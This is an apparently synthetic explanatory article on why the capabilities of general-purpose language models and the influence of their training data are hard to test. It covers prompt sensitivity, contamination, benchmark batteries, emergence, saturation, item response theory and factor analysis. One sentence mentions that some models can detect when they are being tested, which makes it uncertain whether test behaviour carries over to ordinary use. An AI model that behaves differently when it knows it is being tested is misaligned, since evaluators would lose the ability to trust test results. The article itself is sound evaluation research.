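# Testing General-Purpose Language Models: Why Their Capabilities and the Influence of Their Training Data Are Hard to Map

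## What is being tested, and why ordinary software testing does not carry over

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, and it can attempt almost any task a person can put into words. The same model may translate a contract, find a bug in code, answer a chemistry exam question and write a bedtime story. People who build, buy or regulate these models want to know what a given model can do and which parts of its training made it able to do so. Both questions are hard to answer. Engineers test ordinary software against a written description of what it should do, and no such description exists for a language model.

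### How developers make a language model

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a large language model. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, proposed three criteria. The system must model text and be able to generate it. It must have learned from a large corpus, for which they suggest a threshold of a billion tokens (words and fragments of words). And people must use it for tasks other than the one it was trained on. Most of the difficulty in testing comes from this use on other tasks.

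Developers start by gathering text from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out some harmful material. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in this corpus. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The weights come to encode whatever regularities help with prediction, without anyone writing rules of grammar or arithmetic into the model. People cannot simply read these regularities off the weights.

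A freshly pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant or an agent by training it further on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may come from human raters' preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

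After that, anyone can give the model a new task by writing a prompt, which may include instructions, background documents or a few solved examples. This doesn't change the weights. Many recent models generate a long stretch of intermediate reasoning before answering. Developers also use software called scaffolding to connect models to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's command line. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. So "the model" in a test report can mean the bare pretrained network, the post-trained assistant or a whole product, and an ability may be present in one but missing from another.

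### A program without a specification

In ordinary software engineering, a specification comes before the test. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) divide a specification into a statement of what the program should do and a way to verify that an output is right. For a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, the statement is that the output must contain the same numbers in ascending order. A test gives the program 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 and passes if the output is 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 9. If the output is anything else, the developer can trace the fault to a component, then a function, then a line of code.

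A language model can sort the same list when asked in one English sentence, and the test for that task still works. Other prompts are harder to test. "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" doesn't specify whether the traveller starts in Italy or California, ends in France or Texas, and drives or flies. There is no procedure for checking a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that most ordinary specifications are also partial, and that everyday software works well enough with tests that miss many paths through the code. The difference is therefore one of degree for any single task, but it is more fundamental for the model as a whole, which is meant to do whatever users ask, because nobody can specify all of that in advance.

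Running the same prompt twice can give two different answers, so, as *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) points out, testers need to do more than compare the output with one expected string. They also can't trace a wrong answer to a faulty line of code, because the model's behaviour comes from an enormous number of weights acting together.

Machine learning systems did without hand-written rules long before language models, but practitioners still had a workable way to test them. Suppose a bank wants a system that predicts whether a borrower will repay. Its engineers collect past loans with known outcomes, train the system on most of them and hold back the rest. Accuracy on the held-back loans estimates accuracy on new ones, as long as the new borrowers resemble the old. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and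 colleagues (2025) argue that such tests have an obvious target, a bounded range of inputs, and results that another evaluator can reproduce, and that tests of general-purpose models lack all three.

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, observe that the designer of an evaluation used to specify both the training set and the test set, and could keep them apart. Today a developer chooses the training data and often keeps it secret, while other people write the tests and often publish them. Published tests can then end up in the next training corpus, a problem known as contamination.

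### Five obstacles

**The range of inputs is unlimited.** A tester might describe a task by ten features (language, length, subject, tone and so on) and allow five settings for each. That gives 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations, which would take 113 days to test at one per second. An eleventh feature would multiply the total by five, and ten features are already a poor description of what people type.

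Ordinary software cannot be tested exhaustively either, but engineers can cover every small combination of settings without trying to cover the larger ones. This works because, as NIST, the US government's standards agency, reports, one or two parameters cause most software failures, and it has not seen a failure involving more than six. In the example above, there are only 1,125 ways to set a pair of features, and each test covers 45 of them. But the approach requires a list of the parameters that matter, and no one has such a list for prompts, where even a stray name or a change of tone might matter. We also cannot safely assume that a language model's failures involve at most six interacting factors.

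**An ability may stay unknown until someone asks for it.** *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), published by the AI company Anthropic just before chatbots became popular, is the classic statement of this problem. It reports that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and weights. The curve is regular enough to forecast the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet, but specific abilities followed no such curve. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion weights and 80% at 175 billion. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, Gopher, a model from the company DeepMind, stayed under 30% at every size below 6 billion weights and reached 60%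 at 280 billion.

Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. Some of the abruptness probably comes from the scoring, because a sum with one wrong digit counts as wholly wrong, which hides gradual improvement. Even so, a developer in 2022 who knew what the next model's loss would be did not know what the model would be able to do.

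Even after the model was finished, its abilities were not fully known. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, had adapted GPT-3 for role-play, and players found that with the right inputs it would discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict from a short description whether a defendant would reoffend, a task they chose because they think no language model should do it. Their largest model reached 63% accuracy, against 66% for COMPAS, a dedicated risk-scoring tool, and showed a similar racial bias. Those models are many generations old and their scores are out of date, but testers can still find only the abilities that someone thinks to try.

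**Small changes in wording change the answer.** *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character between worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied the effect more systematically by altering the questions in eight well-known benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) without changing the right answers. They added typos, extra spaces or personas, or paraphrased the questions. Average performance fell by up to about 21%, and a single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

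They also worked out how much of a model's unevenness comes from wording. Score each answer *Y* as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and collect the scores for every item under every variant. The variance then splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = *V*(item) + *V*(prompt)

*V*(item) is large when some items are reliably easy and others reliably hard, and *V*(prompt) is large when the same item flips between right and wrong as its wording changes. Two models that both score 50% can have completely different sources of variance. If one always solves the same half of the items, all of its variance is *V*(item); if the other solves every item in half of its wordings, all of its variance is *V*(prompt). Romanou and colleagues found that wording could account for up to half of a model's variance. That is an upper limit, because they ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of wording from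 randomness. Paraphrases by another language model lowered most models' scores only slightly, while typos and spacing changes lowered them more. GPT-5 lost more than the other commercial model, but it ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so its figure probably overstates the problem for people who use it with full reasoning.

**The training data are vast and mostly secret.** A person reading one example per second would need about 32 years to read a billion, so even a complete copy of the corpus would be hard to survey. Outsiders have no such copy for most leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Changes to the index's criteria and the addition of new companies may explain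 some of the fall, though most companies scored in both years also dropped. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found usable information on overlap for 9 of 30 models.

New laws have so far changed little. California has required a summary of training data since January 2026, and the European Union has a similar rule. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no European summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although several small open developers had published good ones. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's Californian disclosure as a list of broad categories, such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and user data, which nobody could use to check whether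 a particular exam was in the corpus. Models with downloadable weights are not much better documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases, and none came with the full account of its data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. A handful of open-data models, such as Olmo and Pythia, are exceptions, because their makers publish the training corpus for anyone to search.

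**Models are replaced within months.** Ganguli and colleagues counted ten language models of GPT-3's scale between May 2020 and January 2022, and the pace has not eased. The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* covers a GPT-5 release from August 2025, while Mozilla's September 2026 survey had already compared open models with Fable 5, a later model from Anthropic. Developers also keep adjusting systems after release, so one product name can refer to several different versions. A careful test takes time to design and check, and by the time its results appear, few people may still use the model it tested.

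### Capability and usual behaviour

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. Neither one success nor one failure settles whether a model has the capacity. For example, a pretrained model may be unable to answer a question in the format a test requires, yet still assign the highest probability to the correct completion.

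A model's capability, meaning what it can do under some prompt and setup, also differs from what it usually does. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls the latter propensity, and illustrates it with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A model that can calculate these averages may still choose the certain $10 if it tends towards caution, or the 1% chance of $500 if it tends towards risk. More capability generally helps, whereas a tendency can do harm by being too strong or too weak. Across six families of models, capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. The researchers had deliberately induced simple tendencies, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary use, but the distinction matters throughout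 the study of testing. A safety team that checks whether a model could help with a cyberattack is testing capability, while a hospital that checks how often it invents a dosage is testing propensity.

### Two mapping problems and six views

Testing a general-purpose language model involves two questions. The first is what a model with given weights can do, and under what conditions. The second is which texts in its training corpus made it act as it does.

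Mapping a model's capabilities and mapping the influence of its training data each make the other easier. A tester who can search the training data can see whether the solution to a problem was already there, and can guess at untested abilities. If the data contains many chess games, for example, the tester might test the model on chess. Conversely, a researcher cannot trace the origin of a behaviour that no one has observed, and without a sound way to measure an ability, cannot tell whether removing some texts weakened it.

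Researchers take four views on how to map a model's abilities. Some would run every model through a large, varied set of tasks under the same conditions and report many scores instead of one. Others think a few underlying abilities explain most of those scores, and would measure these abilities to predict results on new tasks. A third group starts from what training rewards, and designs tests around the places where they expect those rewards to make a model fail. A fourth group treats every score as a lower bound, because more effort at elicitation, meaning better prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training, may bring out more.

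Researchers differ on how to study the effect of training data on a model's behaviour. Some prefer to trace an output back to the training documents that contributed most to it, often using influence functions, which are formulas that estimate a document's effect without retraining the model. Others think the trustworthy way is to change the data, train a second model and compare the two models.

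Two disputes apply to all six. One is whether a high score shows ability or only exposure to the test material. The other is whether behaviour in a test carries over to ordinary use, which has become a more pressing question because some models can now detect that they are being tested.

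## The case for broad batteries of tasks

People use the same language model for translation, coding and medical questions, but a buyer can infer little about its performance on one of these from its score on another. Advocates of broad batteries therefore want every model to attempt the same large and varied set of tasks under the same conditions. They also want several measurements on each task, since a model may answer accurately and still be overconfident, slow or biased. They accept that no battery covers every use, but they expect a wide, standardised sample to show more of a model's strengths and weaknesses than the few results its developer chooses to publish.

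### Two batteries from 2022

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) set out this view most fully in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. Their battery, HELM, first appeared in 2022. They listed what they wanted to measure and then picked the part they could manage, rather than collecting whatever datasets were at hand. The list pairs scenarios with metrics. A scenario combines a task, a kind of text and a language, such as answering questions about Wikipedia articles in English. The metrics are accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typos, fairness across groups and dialects, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Sixteen core scenarios and seven metrics give 112 combinations, and the team measured 98 of them.

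Until then, developers had chosen their own tests for their models. The average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and two prominent models, T5 and an early Anthropic model, had not been tested on any of the same datasets. Liang and colleagues gave 30 models the same prompts, each with the same worked examples, and raised coverage to 96.0%. The 4,939 runs cost about $38,000 in fees to commercial providers and used 19,500 hours of GPU time.

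The extra metrics and scenarios revealed weaknesses that average accuracy would have hidden. On questions about stories, a 530-billion-weight model from Microsoft and Nvidia ranked third with 72.6% accuracy, but its score fell to 38.9% when the testers counted its worst result across typos and similar changes. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the best accuracy overall but scored 40.8% at screening papers for systematic reviews, where several other models reached 97.5%.

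*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed the 204 tasks in BIG-bench, which also dates from 2022. The tasks range from physics problems and logic puzzles to tests of social bias, and human experts attempted them too, to provide a baseline. A group that large will think of tasks that a small team would miss, but nobody can easily tell what the resulting collection leaves out, whereas HELM's designers could point to the parts of their plan they had not covered.

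Most later work used only a fraction of BIG-bench. Researchers dropped tasks with few examples, no human baseline or awkward scoring, and tasks on which some model already beat the average human rater. The remaining 23 tasks became BIG-Bench Hard, as *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) recounts. It served for several years as a standard test of general reasoning. But eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so a model can do fairly well by guessing. This was one reason *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) introduced a harder successor.

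### What large batteries look like in 2026

Neither project is still in active development. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept the software running since June 1, 2026, but they add no new evaluations to its leaderboards.

A widely used successor is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The group's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. The benchmarks include older question sets such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, as well as chess puzzles, research-level mathematics and tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14.

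Before combining the scores, Epoch rescales them so that guessing earns zero. On a test with four options per question, a raw 25% becomes 0% and a raw 62.5% becomes 50%. Epoch also corrects for known mistakes in the tests. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its easier tiers, so Epoch stretched the scale so that the highest achievable score counted as 100%.

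This index keeps HELM's breadth but drops much of the rest of its approach. Models don't all take the same tests (a model needs only four scores to be included), and Epoch AI uses each model's best result across settings instead of fixing one setting for all models. The index also reduces capability to a single number and doesn't cover bias or calibration. In its *FAQ*, Epoch acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering scores or train towards particular benchmarks. Epoch's own runs and the independent leaderboards reduce the problem of selective publication more than that of training towards benchmarks.

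### How precise a score is

A benchmark contains a limited number of items, and another set of similar items would have given a somewhat different score. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* items right, the standard error of its score is approximately

SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

For a model that scores 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the model's accuracy on items of this kind probably lies within 3.5 points of 80%. To halve the standard error, the tester needs four times as many items.

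The difference between two models' scores contains the sampling error of both. If both models score around 80% on separate sets of 500 items, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a lead of less than 5 points could easily be chance. Testers can make the comparison more precise by giving both models the same items and looking only at those where one succeeds and the other fails. Even then, a one-point lead on a test of this size is very weak evidence that one model is better.

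The standard error formula treats the items as random draws from a larger pool. It doesn't measure the quality of that pool, and pursuing breadth can lower it. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked tests of Icelandic, many of them machine-translated from English. Three annotators with training in Icelandic linguistics read 250 of the 9,368 items in a translated version of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and found none of them valid. A score of 80% on the full set would have a standard error of only 0.4 points, but it would be almost useless as a measure of a model's Icelandic.

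EuroEval, a European testing project, includes the translated HellaSwag in its software but leaves it off the published leaderboard. Other flawed tests have been used more. In a reading test supposedly made without machine translation, one answer option that should have named the country Turkey used the Icelandic word for the bird instead. WinoGrande, which human translators had adapted to Icelandic, had no severely flawed items in the sample.

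### The same question in another format

HELM gave every model the same prompts to make the comparison fair, but a model's score could depend heavily on the prompt format. OPT, a model from Meta, scored 79.1% on the English HellaSwag when each possible answer came in a separate prompt, and 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the options appeared together. The best format for one model was not always the best for another, so Liang and colleagues could not find a neutral one.

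In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how prompt format alone affects accuracy. They wrote a small grammar of prompt layouts that varied capitalization, spacing, separators and answer labels but left the question intact. "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE -". For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and recorded the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy.

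The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the spread. Layout also affected which model scored higher. When one of the 13-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2 led the other by at least two points, changing the layout gave the other a lead of at least two points 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant by a standard test on 1,000 items, so estimates of sampling error do not reveal the problem. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a later study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions also changed the models' ranking.

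Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of this came from the scoring. One common method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options and ignores what it would write. Another looks for an exact string. Either can mark a model wrong when it knows the answer but expresses it differently. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers both by the usual rules and with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

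On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, depending on the template. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation across templates from 28 points to half a point. It also made the ranking of the four open models much more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from about 0.3 to 0.92. A judge is not strictly necessary, since software that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally stable results on mathematics problems.

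This explains much of the earlier results, since Sclar and colleagues mostly used a score based on the probabilities of the options. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports this with 140,000 answers from four models. The models' accuracy under different output formats depended heavily on whether the scoring software could read their answers.

Some sensitivity remains, however. Human annotators checked a sample of the answers for Hua and colleagues, and for 73% of questions they gave the same verdict under all 12 templates. For the other 27%, the verdict depended on the template. Average accuracy can hold steady while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, which matters to a person who has only one question. Hua and colleagues did not test typos or spacing changes, the worst of which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by an average of 6.5 points on the multiple-choice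 benchmarks that Romanou and colleagues used.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, found that models become consistent across rewordings as they master a task. They suggest that researchers could spend less effort on measuring robustness separately. The relationship is partly arithmetic, because a model that gets nearly everything right has few answers that could change. The finding still suggests that format matters most on hard tasks, which testers also use to tell the best models apart. Testers can address this with extra work, by running each task in several formats, using a scorer that recognises correct answers in any wording, and reporting the range of scores.

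### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A battery can only test models that already exist, so if abilities appear without warning as models grow, even a very good battery gives little idea of what the next model will do. *Agentic Large Language Models* traces the debate to Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 called an ability emergent if models perform at chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring rule often creates this jump in performance.

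Suppose a task takes ten steps, errors at different steps are independent, and the scorer gives credit only if all ten steps are right. A model with accuracy *p* on each step then gets credit with probability *p*^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Accuracy per step rises by less than a quarter, while the reported score rises about eightfold. Raising accuracy per step by one percentage point adds little more than a point to the score when that accuracy is 0.80, and nearly seven points when it is 0.95. A tester who saw only the final scores would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

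*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the more general case. If a model's underlying skill *z* grows smoothly with its size *s*, as in *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, and the benchmark records a success only when *z* passes a threshold, the recorded result goes from 0 to 1 at a single size even though the skill never jumps.

The GPT-3 addition results from the previous section fit this explanation well. If we treat each answer as three digits that are independently right or wrong, the scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of at most 22%, then 43% and 93%, which rise fairly steadily. The calculation is crude, because carrying links the digits and some sums have four digits, but it makes the jump in scores much less surprising. The same reasoning applies to other tasks with long answers and exact-match scoring.

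This explanation works less well for multiple-choice exams, where the model makes a single choice rather than a chain of steps. Picking an option still involves a threshold, so *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also used continuous scores. At points during training, it tested models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, recording the probability they gave to the correct option and the squared error of all their probabilities. Both measures began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where it finds that jumps remain under a different metric, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also objects to the statistical cut-off in the 2023 paper, under which scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively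 larger models would not count as emergence.

Chance in training may explain some of the remaining jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models trained on addition that differ only in their random starting point. The models fell into separate clusters, roughly those that had learned the task and those that had not, even when scored on a continuous measure (the loss on the token they predicted worst). A developer who trains only one model at each size could therefore see a jump that is partly due to luck. These models were small and trained on one task, so the result is only suggestive for large ones.

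Testers should give partial credit wherever a task allows it, because a per-step score may rise long before the all-or-nothing score does. Sudden jumps in the all-or-nothing score can still matter, since an invoice with one wrong digit is still wrong and a program that almost runs is of little use. A model can therefore become useful abruptly even when its underlying skill grew smoothly.

### Can any battery stand for "everything"?

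*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argued, a year before HELM and BIG-bench appeared, that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

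Raji and colleagues' complaint is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test of general language understanding should base its tasks on an account of what understanding language involves. The developers of GLUE, a leading language battery at the time, instead asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and chose among them largely on practical grounds, such as licences and file formats. ImageNet, its counterpart for recognising objects in pictures, took 45% of its images from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues do not think a bigger collection would solve the problem, because any dataset reflects particular choices and cannot cover an unlimited world.

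The interval of plus or minus 3.5 points assumes that the test items were drawn at random from a defined pool. Nobody has a list of all the tasks people might give a model, so nobody can draw from them at random. The interval therefore applies only to items like those in the test. The uncertainty about a model's general ability is larger, and no formula gives its size.

Liang and colleagues accept much of this. They state that nobody can cover every scenario, and they publish a list of what HELM lacks. A defender of batteries can answer the museum argument by saying that a sample need only be useful. Someone choosing between two models learns more from 16 scenarios run under the same conditions than from two announcements with no test in common. Raji and colleagues object mainly to the claim of generality and do not deny that benchmarks are useful. The defender's reply is persuasive up to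 a point, but usefulness also needs evidence. A battery is a good guide to untested work only if scores on some tasks predict scores on others, which researchers study with factor analysis.

Raji and colleagues prefer benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, along with methods such as audits and error analysis. They quote the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. An average over both tasks hides this difference in requirements, and only a tester who knows the application can set the right standard.

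Some current tests are partial versions of a broad battery. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each of which weights capabilities by how often they appear in the field's real tasks. These weights could understate the importance of rare tasks where a mistake would be disastrous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, reports that models score 60% to 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. On each test the top 15 models score close together, in some cases within 3 points. A law firm may therefore learn more from these tests about how far to trust such models than about which one to buy.

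A test of a specific use is better evidence than a battery for a decision about that use. But it cannot replace a survey of a new model, because a developer who tests only the planned applications will miss abilities nobody planned for, such as skill at breaking into computers.

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

A benchmark saturates when the best models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. Stanford HAI's report finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

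Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks in wide use. For each one they took the gap between the best and the fifth-best model, divided it by the gap's standard error, and turned the result into an index:

*S* = exp(−(gap/SE)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

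That count depends heavily on an unusual formula for the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis. Suppose the best model scores 80% on a 500-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 75%. The usual formula gives an index of 0.03, which they class as low. Theirs treats the 500 items as about 22 and gives 0.85, which they class as high. When they used the usual formula on their data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

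Of its 60 benchmarks, 42.9% of those less than two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those older than five years, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference to saturation, though only four benchmarks did so. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives the same gap more weight when a test has more items. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

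If a test is sound, saturation may simply mean that the best models have mastered the task and all score near the maximum. But a battery of saturated tests can't show which of those models is better or whether the next one has improved, so its maintainers have to keep adding harder benchmarks and find a way to compare new scores with old ones. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains how its index does this using models that have taken both an older and a newer benchmark. Their scores show how much harder the newer one is, and with enough such overlaps Epoch can place models from different years on one scale, even if they share no test. The method works only to the extent that the benchmarks measure a common ability.

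## The case for measuring a few underlying abilities

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the tasks look different. Some researchers conclude that a few underlying abilities account for most of the scores in a large set of tests. They would rather estimate those abilities than keep adding tasks. A tester who knew a model's abilities and what a new task required could predict how the model would do on it. Most of these researchers' methods come from psychologists, who have spent more than a century measuring qualities they cannot observe directly.

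### What a score is evidence of

Psychologists call a quantity such as mathematical ability a construct. An exam score is only an indicator of it, because the score also depends on the wording of the questions, the answer format and luck. Raji and colleagues found that general benchmarks lack construct validity. In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Othniel Kearns tests for it with two checks that the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl set out in 1955. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree with one another more than with tests of something else (discriminant validity).

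If a model's score on one set of mathematics problems predicts its score on another well, the test passes the first check. But if the score predicts the model's score on history trivia equally well, the test fails the second check, and the tester has no evidence of a mathematical ability separate from a general ability to do well on benchmarks. The high correlations that make this approach attractive therefore also make it hard to tell one ability from another.

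### Item response theory

A score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the questions were. Item response theory, which began in educational testing, estimates the ability of the test-taker separately from the difficulty of each question. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The discrimination *a* determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty, and *c* is the chance of guessing right.

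Two questions with four options each, and therefore a *c* of 0.25, might both have a difficulty of 0 but have discriminations of 1 and 3. A model of ability 1 would get the first right with probability 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^−1), or 0.80, and the second with probability 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^−3), or 0.96.

| Ability | Discrimination 1 | Discrimination 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
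| 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The sharper question is much better at separating a model of ability −1 from one of ability 1, but it is nearly useless for comparing abilities 1 and 2, where the other question still shows a gap of 11 points. A benchmark of very sharp questions of similar difficulty would therefore saturate quickly.

The tester knows only which models got which questions right. Software searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit these results. Models that answered different questions can be placed on the same scale if other models answered questions from both sets, as in Epoch's index. But the standard method cannot estimate a question's difficulty until several models have attempted it, so it cannot predict how a model will do on a question nobody has tried. The formula also assumes a single ability, so it doesn't adequately describe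 a model that is strong in law and weak in geometry.

### How many abilities are there?

Factor analysis allows for several abilities and tries to work out how many from the correlations between scores. Its basic equation is

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

For one model, *x* is the list of its benchmark scores, measured from the average, and *f* is a much shorter list of its abilities, or factors. The table *L* contains the loadings, which are the weights of each ability in each benchmark. The last term, *e*, is the part of the scores that the abilities don't explain, including the quirks of a particular benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on reasoning and 0.1 on knowledge. A model that is one standard deviation above average in reasoning and one standard deviation below average in knowledge should score 0.7 standard deviations above average on that benchmark.

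Kearns describes two early attempts to apply this to language models. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on tasks from HELM and found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The fit was below the usual standard in social science, as they expected with so few models. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models, starting from a standard theory of human intelligence that separates abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They could not get that structure to fit. The one that fit had a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, and a smaller factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

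These results do not agree well, which critics of factor analysis attribute to the method itself. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) object that the factors depend on which models and benchmarks are in the sample, so they go out of date as new models arrive. The two studies also used different benchmarks and statistical methods, so the change of models can't explain all of the disagreement. Still, the objection is sound in principle, because factor analysis finds only the abilities on which the sampled models differ. If they all reason about equally badly, reasoning won't appear as a factor, however much it matters for the next generation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that something like this happened before 2025, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

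Language models are also an odd population to sample, because developers may hold back models that do badly in internal tests and many public models are slight modifications of one another. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and discarded most of them, largely to remove these near-duplicates.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

Computer scientists reached the same problem through scaling laws, the formulas that forecast a model's pretraining loss from its size or the computing power used to train it. These formulas work less well across benchmarks and developers, partly because some developers get more ability out of the same computing power than others.

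Ruan and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2024, which they called observational scaling laws. As Kearns explains, they put a short list of capabilities *s* between computing power *C* and the benchmark score:

*s* ≈ *t* log *C* + *v*

score ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−(*β* · *s* + *α*)))

The values *t* and *v* are the same for all models in a family, such as Llama 3.1, and describe how efficiently that family turns computing power into capability. The values *β* and *α* are specific to each benchmark. Because capabilities link the two equations, researchers can fit the second one using models from many developers, without training any themselves.

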